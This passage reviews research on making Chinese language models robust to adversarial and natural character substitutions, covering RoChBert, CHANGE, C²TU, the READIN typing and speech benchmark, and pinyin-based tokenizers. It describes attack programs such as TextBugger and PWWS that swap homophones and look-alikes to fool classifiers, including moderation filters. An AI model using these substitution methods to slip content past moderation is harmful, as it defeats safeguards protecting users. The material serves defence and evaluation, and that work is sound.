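RoChBert applied the graph to BERT-type models. Zhang and colleagues thought that AdvGraph had too few characters and that its image network compared characters mainly by layout. The network placed 微 close to 徵, because both have left, middle and right parts, but far from 薇, which has 微 below a grass component.

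Stroke codes avoid this problem. The code of 薇 is the three strokes of the grass component followed by all 13 strokes of 微, so their longest shared run is the whole of 微. This pair would have had an edge in AdvGraph anyway, because both characters are pronounced *wēi*. The correction matters more for look-alikes with different sounds, such as 部 (*bù*) and 陪 (*péi*), which have the same two components in opposite positions.

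To build the new graph, the team collected candidate pairs from Argot's algorithm, AdvGraph and StoneSkipping. They scored each pair by its longest common run of strokes and the distance between the image network's outputs, and kept the pairs above a threshold. The graph has 7,707 characters and 109,706 edges. The paper reports 32,894 sound relations and 81,108 shape relations, 4,296 more in total than the number of edges, presumably because some pairs both look and sound alike. Each character has about 28 neighbours on average, a tenth of the number in StoneSkipping.

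RoChBert leaves the input of the language model unchanged and adds the graph after its last layer. The language model reads a text of l characters and produces a list of numbers for each, H₁. Separately, the program looks up each character's node2vec embedding, which gives H₂. A further layer T₁, of the same kind as those inside BERT, mixes H₂ across the characters, and a linear layer compresses the result into one list for the whole text:

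H₃ = Wᵀ T₁(H₂) + b

The model copies H₃ once for each character, joins the copies H₃′ to H₁, and mixes the two in another layer:

H₄ = T₂(H₁ ⊕ H₃′)

A classifier then takes H₄ as input. The node embeddings stay frozen during fine-tuning so that training on meaning cannot overwrite the sound and shape information they encode. The graph has no nodes for Latin letters, digits, punctuation or very rare characters. Zhang and colleagues compress the graph features into one list partly to reduce the effect of these gaps.

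Adding the graph last makes RoChBert easy to attach to any BERT-type model, but BERT's twelve layers have already processed 薇信 as two unrelated characters before H₃ is added. Every position also gets the same summary of the text's sounds and shapes. ChineseBERT and RoCBert instead let one character's features influence the reading of its neighbours from an early layer.

### Training on the intermediate texts of an attack

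Like TextBugger and PWWS, most attack programs change one word at a time and check the model's confidence after each change. Ordinary adversarial training keeps only the final text, the one that fooled the model. RoChBert also keeps the texts on the way there. Its algorithm goes through the training set as follows:

1. Classify the text. If the model gets it wrong, skip it.
2. Change one more word, as the attack program directs, and store the new version.
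3. Repeat until the model's label changes or no unaltered words remain.
4. If the label changed and the share of altered characters is below a limit ε_max, add all the stored versions to the new training set, with the original label.
5. Stop once the new set is larger than the original one, then add the original texts.

In an invented example, a model is 99% confident that the hotel review 服务很差房间又脏又吵 ("The service is terrible, and the room is dirty and noisy") is negative. Replacing 差 with 叉 lowers its confidence to 90%, then replacing 脏 with 赃 lowers it to 71%, and then replacing 吵 with 抄 lowers it to 42%, which changes the predicted label. Ordinary adversarial training would get one new example from this attack, while RoChBert would get three, one from each replacement, all labelled "negative".

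The algorithm provides examples of graded difficulty, but it puts them all in one set and doesn't order them. Zhang and colleagues still present this as a form of curriculum learning, in which a model trains on easy examples before hard ones.

The main benefit is cost, since a single attack may query the model hundreds of times. If the new set needs |D| texts, the average text has l characters and each successful attack yields at most l × ε_max versions, the number of successful attacks n must satisfy

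n ≥ |D| / (l × ε_max)

For the product and hotel reviews, with 9,600 training texts of 108 characters on average and a limit of 0.45, this gives 9,600 / 48.6, or about 198. In practice the program used more, 1,653 texts with TextBugger and 2,438 with PWWS, because most attacks succeed after a few changes and so produce few versions. That is still only 17% and 25% of the training set.

On these reviews, RoChBert also resisted attack better than BERT with ordinary adversarial training on the full set. When TextBugger could change at most 20% of the characters, its success rate was 69.3% against plain BERT, 64.1% against the adversarially trained BERT and 34.9% against RoChBert. Part of this gap comes from the graph, which the adversarially trained model lacked, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the intermediate texts. Ordinary adversarial training did slightly better against random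 replacement without a cap, which succeeded 36.2% of the time, compared with 39.5% for RoChBert.

### How much RoChBert lowered attack success

The paper's abstract reports that RoChBert lowers the success rates of uncapped and capped attacks by 59.43 and 39.33 percentage points, with a clean accuracy of 93.30%. These figures all come from BERT-wwm-ext on film comments, attacked with TextBugger. The paper covers four models and four datasets, and the table shows how much the drop in success rate, in percentage points, varies across the 16 combinations.

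| Attack | Smallest fall | Median fall | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger, no cap | 13.9 | 39.2 | 75.8 |
| TextBugger, 20% cap | 11.7 | 25.5 | 42.9 |
| PWWS, no cap | −2.8 (a rise) | 11.6 | 30.7 |
| PWWS, 20% cap | 10.2 | 16.4 | 36.0 |

RoChBert lowered the success rate of both attacks under the cap in every combination, but the headline improvement is far larger than the typical one. Without a cap, PWWS still fooled the defended models on 44% to 77% of texts. When the attack picked its targets at random under the cap, RoChBert was easier to fool than the plain model in nine of the 16 combinations, by at most six percentage points, though success rates there were already low.

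The gains almost disappeared on very short text. When the attacks changed the short second sentence of each inference pair, uncapped attack success stayed above 95% for every defended model. Against BERT, the capped success rate for PWWS fell only from 52.3% to 47.4%.

The paper describes the method as making models more robust without sacrificing clean accuracy. This is nearly true of the reviews, film comments and news, where the largest loss was 1.1 points and many models improved slightly. On sentence inference, BERT lost more than four points with TextBugger examples, and the other three models lost between 2.2 and 3.1 points with examples from TextBugger or PWWS. This is likely because inference often depends on a single word. If an altered sentence no longer supports the same conclusion, the model trains on a wrong label.

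### What the graph and the training texts each contribute

Zhang and colleagues tested the parts separately on one dataset, with BERT classifying film comments under TextBugger.

| Version | Clean accuracy | Success, no cap | Success, 20% cap | Characters changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 93.02% | 78.75% | 60.19% | 13.8% |
| Graph only | 93.05% | 71.53% | 50.32% | 16.4% |
| Augmentation only | 93.85% | 68.01% | 48.01% | 17.6% |
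| Graph and augmentation, simply joined | 94.15% | 73.16% | 19.36% | 40.7% |
| Full RoChBert | 92.75% | 36.36% | 29.22% | 12.4% |

The graph alone lowered uncapped success by seven points and the augmentation alone by eleven. A graph therefore helps a BERT-type model that has seen no altered text, but much less than it helped AdvGraph's smaller classifiers. The reason may be the same as for ChineseBERT, which can ignore its sound and shape features because clean training text doesn't require them.

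The last two rows favour the full system less than the paper suggests. Zhang and colleagues argue that the extra mixing layers are necessary because the simply joined version, which lacks them, has a high uncapped rate (73.16%). Under the cap, however, the simpler version was fooled less often than the full system (19.36% against 29.22%), and it was more accurate on clean text. Without the cap, attackers had to change 41% of the characters on average to fool it, which often makes a comment hard to read. The simpler version looks better for a moderator who cares only about attacks that people can still understand. The test covers one dataset, one model and one attack, so a different combination might favour the full system.

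### An attack that was missing from the training

The main results use the same attack program for training and testing. To see whether the robustness carries over to another attack, the team trained RoChBert on texts altered by TextBugger and attacked it with PWWS. The table shows PWWS's success rate against BERT, first without a cap and then with one.

| Dataset | Plain BERT | RoChBert trained on PWWS | RoChBert trained on TextBugger |
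|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 83.6% / 67.7% | 65.2% / 31.6% | 64.9% / 28.1% |
| Film comments | 76.7% / 61.1% | 68.7% / 46.7% | 63.2% / 27.3% |
| News topics | 81.3% / 25.6% | 66.4% / 5.1% | 81.1% / 7.0% |
| Sentence inference | 58.7% / 42.3% | 43.6% / 29.7% | 43.8% / 30.6% |

Training on the other program worked about as well as training on PWWS itself, and on the film comments it worked better. The exception is uncapped attacks on the news texts, where the success rate barely fell, from 81.31% to 81.08%, though PWWS had to change an average of 62% of the characters, up from 45%. The capped rate on the same texts fell from 25.64% to 6.95%.

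The news results also put RoChBert's most impressive figure in doubt. Without a cap, TextBugger succeeded on only 9.7% of news texts against the model trained on TextBugger, while PWWS succeeded on 81.1%. Both programs draw on the same pool of similar-sounding and similar-looking substitutes, so most texts had alterations that would fool the model, but TextBugger failed to find them. The training had made the model resistant to TextBugger's way of searching as well as to altered characters.

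PWWS was thus an unseen attack program that used familiar kinds of replacement. Zhang and colleagues left out character splitting, symbol insertion and synonyms. They argue that simple rules can filter most of these and that adversarial training handles synonyms, but they did not test either claim. Inserted symbols and pinyin were the most common alterations in the posts that the TextShield team collected from real users, and RoChBert's graph has no nodes for either.

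### CHANGE: writing the candidates into the input

CHANGE, by Xiong and colleagues, uses its graph to add the possible original characters to the text, and the language model chooses among them. It does not use node embeddings. The graph stores triples of a character, a type of change and another character, where the change is a homophone, a visual look-alike or a replacement by pinyin. Unlike RoChBert's graph, it therefore covers Latin spellings.

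At fine-tuning and in use, the method changes each input in three steps. It begins by computing how probable each character is in its context. If f_w(C) is the model's score for the character w in the context C, this probability is

P(wᵢ | C) = e^(f_wᵢ(C)) / Σⱼ e^(f_wⱼ(C))

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. The method marks the least probable k% of the characters as suspects. It then looks up each suspect in the graph and appends the candidate originals to the end of the text, each between markers that name the type of change. Finally, it restricts which parts of the input can exchange information. The original characters all see each other as usual, but a candidate can interact only with the suspect it might replace.

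In one of the paper's examples, a message about an uncollected parcel has 筷递 for 快递 ("express delivery"), with 筷 ("chopsticks") in place of its homophone 快. The method appends 快, 块 and any other candidates. The model can use each of them directly when it represents 筷, but not when it represents the rest of the sentence, so a wrong candidate such as 块 does limited harm. Keeping the original text also avoids the main weakness of spelling correctors, which pass only their own guess to the classifier.

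The first step limits which altered characters the method can detect. If a typist writes 不在 for 不再, the result is a common word, and the model may assign it a fairly high probability. An odd substitute in spam is easier to detect. A correct but rare name can also look suspicious, but then the candidates only add noise.

Fine-tuning alone does little to teach the model how to use the candidates, so Xiong and colleagues added a short stage of further pretraining on 13 gigabytes of text that a program had altered using the graph. They trained the model on three tasks: marking which characters the program had altered, predicting a hidden type of change, and predicting a hidden candidate. The inputs include false candidates alongside the true one. About ten hours of this training had a strong effect, far less time than it takes to pretrain a model such as RoCBert from scratch.

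The table shows F1 scores for each model alone, with the candidates added at fine-tuning, and with both the candidates and the extra pretraining (full CHANGE). Argot generated the attacks on the headlines and question pairs, and the notifications are real phone messages.

| Model | Headlines | Question pairs | Notifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-wwm | 49.63 / 50.94 / 52.87 | 59.43 / 60.84 / 62.71 | 82.76 / 84.06 / 85.93 |
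| MacBERT | 51.54 / 52.62 / 54.22 | 61.50 / 62.40 / 64.20 | 84.74 / 85.69 / 87.01 |
| RoCBert | 51.83 / 52.84 / 54.22 | 62.07 / 62.18 / 63.03 | 85.94 / 86.81 / 87.61 |

Every score rose, by about one to three points in total. RoCBert started highest and gained least on all three tasks, as expected, since it had already trained on altered text. MacBERT with CHANGE scored higher than plain RoCBert on all three, so a short additional training stage can make an ordinary model about as robust as RoCBert's long pretraining does. The gains on the notifications are the most relevant to moderation, but that test set has only about 400 messages. RoCBert's higher recall there amounts to about three more of the 200 toxic messages caught.

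The paper also attacked the headlines and question pairs with substitutions from its own graph. CHANGE raised scores by an average of 2.7 points under this attack, similar to the 2.5 under Argot. The attack favours the defence, because the right character is nearly always among the candidates. The text of the paper gives smaller averages, 1.21 and 1.03 points, which don't match its tables. On unaltered text, CHANGE had little effect. BERT-wwm gained 0.2 points on headlines and 0.6 on question pairs, while RoCBert gained 0.9 on headlines and lost 0.6 on question pairs.

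It is harder to tell how much of this improvement comes from the graph. Removing any one of the three pretraining tasks lowered BERT-wwm's score on Argot's headlines by 0.9 to 1.3 points, but the team did not train a model on the same altered text without the candidates, so some of the improvement may come from additional training on altered characters. The team also did not compare CHANGE with AdvGraph, RoChBert or ordinary adversarial training.

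Xiong and colleagues also tested one large language model, gpt-3.5-turbo, on the headlines. Its score fell from 43.68 on unaltered text to 40.02 under the graph attack and 37.45 under Argot. The score on unaltered text was probably low because the model had not been fine-tuned on the task. Newer models have since replaced it.

### Why a graph needs context

C²TU, which restores disguised toxic words, also uses a graph to propose originals and a language model to choose among them. Ma and colleagues tested the graph without the language model on a set of disguised toxic posts. Replacing every string that the graph could link to a listed word restored 78% of the altered characters, but fewer than 10% of the replacements were correct. With a large language model choosing, 90% of the replacements were correct, but only 64% of the altered characters were restored. Sound-alikes are so common in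 Chinese that most of the graph's links are coincidences, and the relevant ones can be identified only from the surrounding words.

The same test showed that the judge needs the graph. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, given a prompt but no graph or word list, reached F1 scores of 16.0 and 20.2 for restoring whole sentences, while C²TU reached 70.0 with Baichuan2-7B, a much smaller model. Some of that gap comes from C²TU's list of toxic words, which supplies the words to look for.

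The graph is also easy to replace. When Ma and colleagues swapped the homophone graph for one of similar shapes and changed nothing else, the method scored 94.9 for correcting whole sentences with look-alike substitutions, against 67.9 for a spelling corrector built on a language model. If the altered texts came from the same character library as the graph, 94.9 is a best case, because the method would have no candidate to consider when a writer used a look-alike missing from the library.

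## Typing and speech errors: the READIN benchmark and sub-character tokenization

Programs generated the altered text in the RoCBert, RoChBert and CHANGE experiments, except for some messages that users had disguised by hand. Si and colleagues built READIN to test Chinese models on natural noise. They paid people to re-enter the test sets of four existing tasks, three times with a pinyin keyboard and three times by speech.

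| Task (dataset) | What the model does | Test items | What people re-entered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question matching (AFQMC) | Decides whether two customer questions about financial services mean the same | 4,317 | Both questions |
| Reading comprehension (CMRC2018) | Finds the answer to a question in a passage | 3,219 | The question |
| Database queries (CSpider) | Turns a question into SQL, a language for querying databases | 1,034 | The question |
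| Translation (WMT2021) | Translates Chinese news into English | 1,948 | The Chinese sentence |

The training data stayed clean, so unless a developer adds errors to it, the benchmark measures how well a model handles errors it was not trained on.

### How people re-entered the text

Three people typed each sentence, each with a different input program (Microsoft, QQ or Sogou). The programs suggest different words in different orders for the same letters, so the same slip can lead to different text. In a trial run, some typists checked and corrected their work, so the team banned later corrections. To discourage checking, it also asked typists who fell well below 40 characters a minute, the average pace in the trials, to redo the work faster. The typed versions therefore contain mistakes that many people would fix before sending a message.

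For the speech versions, the team chose ten speakers aged 32 to 64 from a larger pool to get a wide range of accents. The speakers recorded the sentences on their phones in their own accented Mandarin, with ordinary background noise such as office talk or traffic. Three speakers from different dialect groups read each sentence, and a commercial iFlytek program transcribed the recordings.

The ten speakers came from six provinces, from Heilongjiang in the north-east to Sichuan and Hunan. None came from Guangdong or Fujian, where many people grow up speaking Cantonese, Hakka or Southern Min. *Summary of the ChinaVoices Challenge 2026* (2026) reports that Hakka and Southern Min were among the hardest of 16 categories for the challenge's dialect speech recognition systems. Transcribing a dialect is a different task from transcribing accented Mandarin, but READIN probably leaves out some of the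 accents that are hardest to recognize.

### What the errors look like

One customer question, about the credit service Huabei, is 花呗怎么不能提额了 ("Why can't I raise my limit on Huabei?"). A typist entered 花呗怎么不能贴了, with 贴 ("stick") in place of 提额 ("raise the limit"), because 提额 (*tí é*) and 贴 (*tiē*) are both typed as *tie*. When a speaker's accent changed the tone of 花 (*huā*), the speech recognition program wrote 画 (*huà*, "paint"). It also wrote 饿 ("hungry") for 额.

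The typed version differs from the original by one replacement and one deletion, and the spoken version by two replacements. The original has nine characters, so both have an error rate of 2/9, or 22%. The table shows the average rate over all versions and the rate counting only the worst of each text's three versions.

| Dataset | Typed, average | Typed, worst | Spoken, average | Spoken, worst |
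|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question matching | 18.8% | 27.5% | 30.9% | 44.1% |
| Reading comprehension | 17.4% | 26.9% | 25.1% | 38.1% |
| Database queries | 17.4% | 25.7% | 13.3% | 21.8% |
| Translation | 17.7% | 25.1% | 21.6% | 30.8% |

The typed versions contain nearly as many changes as the 20% cap in attack tests allows, though nobody chose the changes to mislead a model.

The team recorded the typists' screens and used the recordings to trace the errors in 240 typed sentences. Some people typed each syllable in full, and others typed only its first letters.

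| | Full pinyin | First letters only |
|---|---|---|
| Right keys, wrong word chosen | 39.3% | 16.7% |
| Wrong keys | 29.8% | 14.3% |

Only the errors in the top left cell, where the typist spelled out the right syllables but chose the wrong word, must have the same pinyin as the intended text. Abbreviated input can produce words that sound quite different. One typist entered *y j l* for 要尽力 ("must do our best", *yào jìn lì*) and got 药剂量 ("dose of medicine", *yào jì liàng*). The same sentence, about stopping a virus from spreading further, also has 发展 ("develop") for 防止 ("prevent") and 开始 ("begin") for 扩散 ("spread"). Both wrong words have the same initials as the right ones, which is consistent with abbreviated input. In all, seven of the 15 characters are wrong.

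Swapped letters can affect several words. A question about Detroit's Second Baptist Church (第二浸信会) became one about 地热进行会, which begins with "geothermal", because the typist wrote *re* for *er*. In speech input, one speaker's *jin xin* came out as *qing xing* ("situation"). The recognition software is also biased toward likely word sequences, so 8缸或 ("8 cylinders or") became 八港货 ("eight Hong Kong goods").

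To compare these errors with generated ones, the team replaced random characters with homophones from a dictionary and showed two judges 160 sentence pairs for each input method. The judges found the human error more plausible in 87.5% of the typed pairs and 86.3% of the spoken pairs. In one generated sentence, 病毒 ("virus") became the non-word 病独, the kind of error that RoCBert's generator also makes.

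### Scores on clean, typed and spoken text

Si and colleagues tested the base versions of RoBERTa-wwm and MacBERT on question matching and reading comprehension. For database queries, they used DG-SQL, which is built on a multilingual version of BERT. For translation, they used the multilingual model mBART50 without further training.

Each model gets two scores. If pⱼ is the score on version j of a test item, the first is the mean (p₁ + p₂ + p₃)/3 and the second is the minimum of p₁, p₂ and p₃, both averaged over all items. A model that answers correctly on two of an item's three versions gets 0.67 for that item on the first measure and 0 on the second. The table gives the mean, with the minimum in brackets. All figures are percentages of correct answers except the translation scores, which are BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation.

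| Task and model | Clean | Typed | Spoken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that match, RoBERTa-wwm | 78.92 | 42.75 (15.17) | 27.75 (5.68) |
| Questions that match, MacBERT | 80.04 | 48.33 (18.83) | 26.68 (5.16) |
| Questions that differ, RoBERTa-wwm | 65.75 | 81.87 (65.85) | 87.80 (73.81) |
| Questions that differ, MacBERT | 62.09 | 76.77 (58.29) | 87.88 (73.77) |
| Reading comprehension, RoBERTa-wwm | 69.78 | 60.84 (46.69) | 55.97 (40.73) |
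| Reading comprehension, MacBERT | 67.69 | 56.71 (41.29) | 51.81 (35.94) |
| Database queries, DG-SQL | 44.87 | 28.85 (11.99) | 33.40 (24.18) |
| Translation, mBART50 | 23.19 | 16.35 (9.37) | 16.74 (10.82) |

Scores fell on every task, and reading comprehension dropped 9 to 16 points even though the passages had no errors. Speech errors lowered scores more than typing errors did on question matching and reading comprehension. They lowered scores less on database queries, where the spoken versions had fewer errors, and slightly less on translation, where the spoken versions had more.

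In question matching, the models became much worse at recognizing questions that match and better at recognizing questions that differ. Si and colleagues explain that the models had learned a shortcut in training, treating two questions as equivalent if they shared many words. Entering both questions again produces different errors in each, so they share fewer words and the model answers "different" more often. The team therefore treats better accuracy on matching questions as a sign of robustness if accuracy on clean text doesn't drop much.

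That measure is flawed because a model could improve on it just by answering "same" more often. A fairer summary is the mean of the accuracies on the two kinds of pair, which is 50% for a model that always gives the same answer. For RoBERTa-wwm, this mean falls from 72.3% on clean text to 62.3% on typed text and 57.8% on spoken text. Macro-F1, which also weighs the two kinds equally, falls similarly for both models, from 68 or 69 on clean text to about 60 on typed text and 44 to 47 on spoken text.

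### Why generated noise helped so little

The team tried two ways to make the two BERT-type models more robust. First, they doubled the training set by adding a copy of each example with random homophones substituted in. Si and colleagues call this adversarial data augmentation, although they did not search for changes that fool the model. Second, they used a commercial typo corrector to repair the test text before the model read it.

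The table shows mean accuracy on matching and differing questions, then the share of correct answers in reading comprehension, each on clean, typed and spoken text.

| Version | Question matching | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-wwm | 72.3 / 62.3 / 57.8 | 69.8 / 60.8 / 56.0 |
| with generated noise | 70.1 / 62.4 / 59.0 | 59.3 / 53.0 / 48.3 |
| with corrector | 72.3 / 61.4 / 57.8 | 69.8 / 60.8 / 56.0 |
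| MacBERT | 71.1 / 62.6 / 57.3 | 67.7 / 56.7 / 51.8 |
| with generated noise | 71.1 / 63.8 / 60.6 | 59.2 / 54.1 / 49.0 |
| with corrector | 71.1 / 61.5 / 57.2 | 67.7 / 56.7 / 51.8 |

Generated noise raised MacBERT's accuracy on the spoken versions of matching questions from 26.68% to 45.44%, but lowered its accuracy on differing questions from 87.88% to 75.68%, so most of the gain came from answering "same" more often. When the two accuracies are averaged, generated noise recovered between 0.1 and 3.3 points of losses that ranged from 8.5 to 14.6.

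The main reason is probably that homophone substitution imitates only some of the errors. At most 39% of the traced typing errors came from typing the right syllables and then choosing the wrong word. The program also changes single characters, while people get whole words wrong, and it never changes the length of a sentence, while real errors often do, as when 贴 replaced 提额. *A Training-free LLM-based Approach to General Chinese Character Error Correction* (2025) gives another example, in which 曲安 (*qū ān*) became 圈 (*quān*). A corrector that had to preserve the number of characters could not fix this error.

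On question matching, generated noise helped more with speech errors than with typing errors, which fits this explanation. Most speech recognition errors replace a correct character with a wrong one. In the *Summary of the ChinaVoices Challenge 2026*, such substitutions made up 83% to 87% of three systems' errors. But accents also change sounds in regular ways, such as *jin* to *qing*, and random homophones don't reproduce these changes.

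Training on generated noise lowered RoBERTa-wwm's clean score on reading comprehension by more than ten points, and the model also did worse on typed and spoken questions than it had without the extra training. Si and colleagues do not explain the loss or say whether the program also altered the passages. If it did, the model was trained to find answers in damaged passages but tested on clean ones.

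Some of the loss may also be impossible to recover. A person who saw only the sentence about a dose of medicine could hardly guess that the original was about stopping a virus. The team did not measure how well people perform the four tasks on the re-entered text, so the best achievable score is unknown.

The corrector made question matching on typed text slightly worse, possibly because it repaired the two questions differently and so further reduced their overlap. The only clear improvements were also on typed text, where the score on database queries rose from 28.85% to 30.24% and the translation score rose from 16.35 to 17.59. On spoken text the corrector hardly changed any score, and RoBERTa-wwm's results were identical to two decimal places with and without it. The corrector and the speech recognizer both came from iFlytek. A recognizer already prefers plausible word sequences, so a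 corrector may find few of its mistakes.

### Rewriting characters before the tokenizer splits them

Training on generated noise has to teach a model thousands of interchangeable pairs separately, such as 在 and 再 or 毒 and 独, whereas a tokenizer can link them all at once. *Sub-Character Tokenization for Chinese Pretrained Language Models* (Si, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) rewrites each character as a short code for its sound or shape before splitting the text into units. The same three people led this project and READIN, and they later added a test on READIN's spoken questions to the paper.

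The method first replaces every character with its code and adds the symbol # to mark where the character ends. In the pinyin version, the code consists of the letters, the tone and an index, a number that distinguishes characters with the same pronunciation. A standard program then builds a vocabulary from the coded text, in which frequent strings become single units. A unit can be part of a character, a whole character or several characters. The vocabulary has 22,675 units, about the size of the Chinese BERT's, and the language model has the standard BERT architecture.

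For example, 我再试 means "I'll try again". If a typist picks the wrong homophone for 再 (*zài*), the sentence becomes 我在试, "I'm trying". The table shows what three tokenizers receive. The index numbers are invented.

| Version | 我再试 | 我在试 |
|---|---|---|
| Character tokenizer | 我 再 试 | 我 在 试 |
| Pinyin with index | wǒ1#zài2#shì5# | wǒ1#zài1#shì5# |
| Pinyin without index | wǒ#zài#shì# | wǒ#zài#shì# |

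With the index, the codes for 在 and 再 differ by one symbol (*zài1#* and *zài2#*). Because both characters are very common, each code is likely to become a separate unit, and the model would then look up two unrelated embeddings, as BERT does.

Without the index, the two sentences have the same code. The tokenizer therefore produces the same tokens for both, and the model gives the same answer. Because this follows from the code, it holds for every character and any number of errors, and the model doesn't need noisy training data to learn it.

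### The cost of dropping the index

The model without the index also cannot tell the two sentences apart when the writer chose each character correctly, so it has to work out from the surrounding text whether the person is trying or will try again. 他 ("he"), 她 ("she") and 它 ("it") are all pronounced *tā*, so the model cannot distinguish a sentence about a woman from the same sentence about a man. Listeners usually resolve this ambiguity in spoken Chinese from context, but a short headline or search query may not provide enough.

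The model is also harder to use for generating text. If it predicts *zài#*, another program has to choose between 在 and 再. Si and colleagues tested only tasks where a model classifies text or picks out an answer. They expected text generation to need more work, even for versions with an index, because a model could produce fragments that do not form a character.

The guarantee covers only exact homophones, because the code includes the tone. One READIN typist wrote 历程 (*lì chéng*) for 里程 (*lǐ chéng*), and these have different codes. Such errors are common because people type without tones. Dropping the tone from the code would cover them, but would give many more characters the same code. The guarantee also doesn't cover confusions of syllable boundaries, because the symbol # distinguishes *qū#ān#* from *quān#*. Nor does it cover mistyped letters or most abbreviation errors.

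### Accuracy and speed on clean text

To compare tokenizers, Si and colleagues pretrained a new model for each one, with the same settings, on 2.3 gigabytes of text from Baidu's online encyclopedia. Most had six layers, half as many as the standard BERT. Across ten tasks, the version with pinyin and an index averaged 71.3% (the paper gives 71.42%, which doesn't match its ten scores), compared with 70.8% for a character tokenizer. A version based on Wubi, a keyboard code for the components of characters, averaged 71.4%.

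The pinyin version's half-point lead comes from two tasks. It gained 3 points on classifying long descriptions of phone apps and 2.5 points on a test of what pronouns refer to, while its gains and losses on the other eight tasks cancelled out. The pronoun test has only about 300 questions, and its scores varied by 1.5 to 2 points between training runs. In 12-layer models, the pinyin version led by 0.6 points, both before and after further pretraining on 22 gigabytes of web text.

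The sound information in pinyin does not seem to help on clean text. The team also tried stroke codes, other keyboard codes based on components, and a random five-digit number for each character. The random numbers averaged 69.95% over seven tasks, compared with 70.16% for pinyin and 69.33% for strokes.

The codes do make text shorter. A character tokenizer uses most of its vocabulary on thousands of characters, while a sub-character tokenizer can build rare characters from a few small pieces, which leaves room for common words and phrases. The table shows the average number of units per text and the fine-tuning time compared with the character tokenizer.

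| Tokenizer | App descriptions | Time | News headlines | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 289.0 | 100% | 22.0 | 100% |
| Subwords (ordinary method) | 255.2 | 92.6% | 20.1 | 99.9% |
| Pinyin with index | 185.2 | 70.4% | 16.1 | 83.8% |
| Pinyin without index | 175.4 | 68.9% | 15.2 | 82.7% |

The advantage over the ordinary subword method shrinks in larger vocabularies, which have room for common words anyway. On the app descriptions, the pinyin version without an index needed 31% fewer units with a vocabulary of 22,675, but only 7% fewer with one of 60,000. Many current large language models have vocabularies of more than 100,000 units, so they would probably gain little speed from the method.

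### Generated errors against spoken ones

To test robustness, Si and colleagues replaced up to 37.5% of the characters in the test texts with random homophones. The models had trained only on clean text. The table shows accuracy on news headlines and on sentence inference.

| Tokenizer | Headlines: clean | 15% replaced | 37.5% replaced | Inference: clean | 15% replaced | 37.5% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
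| Characters | 64.10 | 58.96 | 25.20 | 68.37 | 56.85 | 36.36 |
| Subwords | 64.09 | 57.75 | 25.72 | 68.84 | 56.49 | 38.28 |
| Pinyin with index | 63.68 | 56.67 | 27.53 | 67.70 | 54.39 | 37.33 |
| Pinyin without index | 63.28 | 63.28 | 63.28 | 67.91 | 67.91 | 67.91 |

The version without an index lost no accuracy, which was guaranteed because the replacements all have the same code as the originals. These scores confirm that the tokenizer works as designed, but they are little evidence of how it handles other kinds of errors. The scores on clean text are more informative because they show how its accuracy compares with the character tokenizer's. The version without an index scored 0.8 points lower on headlines and 0.5 lower on inference, but half a point higher on multiple-choice reading. The team did not report its scores on the pronoun test or on finding names, where confusing homophones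 could matter more.

The version with an index, the number that tells homophones apart, was no more robust than the character tokenizer. With 15% of the characters replaced, it did worse on both tasks in the table. Coding characters by sound therefore did not help by itself, and the benefit came from removing the index.

On READIN, however, the team tested only the version with the index. On the spoken versions of matching questions, that version was right 45.24% of the time, compared with 44.11% for the character tokenizer and 42.21% for the subword tokenizer. Its lead over the character tokenizer is only about one point, and the paper reports no scores for differing questions, so the lead could reflect a greater tendency to answer "same". Neither paper shows how the version without an index performs on errors that people made.

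The READIN experiments combined the tokenizer with generated noise in training, again on matching questions only.

| Model | Clean | Typed | Spoken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subwords | 75.81 | 49.63 | 42.21 |
| Subwords, with generated noise | 69.76 | 49.39 | 46.35 |
| Pinyin with index | 73.99 | 50.88 | 45.24 |
| Pinyin with index, with generated noise | 73.73 | 54.16 | 52.93 |

Training on generated noise raised the pinyin model's accuracy on spoken questions by nearly eight points and barely changed its accuracy on clean ones. The subword model gained four points on spoken questions but lost six on clean ones. The pinyin code may make the noise easier to learn from because it splits rarer characters into letters that their homophones share. The model can then learn from one pair of homophones to ignore the index in other pairs. That would make pinyin encoding and noise training complementary,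 but without scores for the questions that differ, it is unclear how much of the gain is real.

### Large language models and input errors

All these models are much smaller than today's large language models, and few tests of the newer models use text that Chinese speakers typed or dictated. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) simulates typing errors from each language's keyboard layout but leaves out Chinese. Chinese typing errors also depend on the input program, so a keyboard layout alone can't predict them. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026) compares typed and spoken input, but its typing errors are slips on a QWERTY keyboard, such as hitting a neighbouring key or dropping a letter.

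The closest recent test is in Japanese, which people also type phonetically and convert with software. Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, gave 384 multiple-choice questions to eleven models with 0.5 to 20 billion parameters. They altered about 10% of the eligible characters or words in each question and left the answer choices alone. Average accuracy was 60.9% on the original questions. Accuracy fell to 56.2% when a program swapped two typed letters before conversion, and to 54.2% when the program replaced one letter. Choosing the wrong homophone lowered accuracy only to 60.5%.

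A wrong letter does more damage than a wrong homophone because the software converts the misspelled text into nonsense. *Tango* (単語, "word") mistyped as *hango* became 派n後. A wrong homophone leaves a real word and the rest of the question intact. One question had "original sin" in place of "currently" (both *genzai*), and a model still answered it correctly. Accuracy fell more on commonsense questions, from 84.7% to 73.8% with swapped letters and to 73.0% with replaced ones. If Chinese behaves similarly, the 44% of READIN's typing errors that began with wrong keys would reduce current models' accuracy most, and homophone training and pinyin tokenizers handle these errors worst.

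The homophone result may be too favourable. Mibayashi and Ohshima swapped only words from a prepared list, so questions without those words may have stayed unchanged. They also generated the errors with a program and tested no model above 20 billion parameters.

Some results suggest that large models would also benefit from being given the pronunciation of characters. *Phun-Bench* (Yue, Shen and Lu, 2026) replaced the characters of common Chinese idioms with homophones and asked models for the original. GPT-4o recovered 61.8% of them and DeepSeek-V3 66.4%, while three native speakers got nearly all of a smaller sample right. Given the pinyin instead of the wrong characters, GPT-4o recovered 94.6% and DeepSeek-V3 99.6%. Both could also convert the characters to pinyin almost perfectly, so they could do each step separately but often failed to do both at once. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at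 length before it answers, recovered 97.7% from the characters alone. Unlike most text with typing errors, the idioms had no surrounding text and often no correct characters left.

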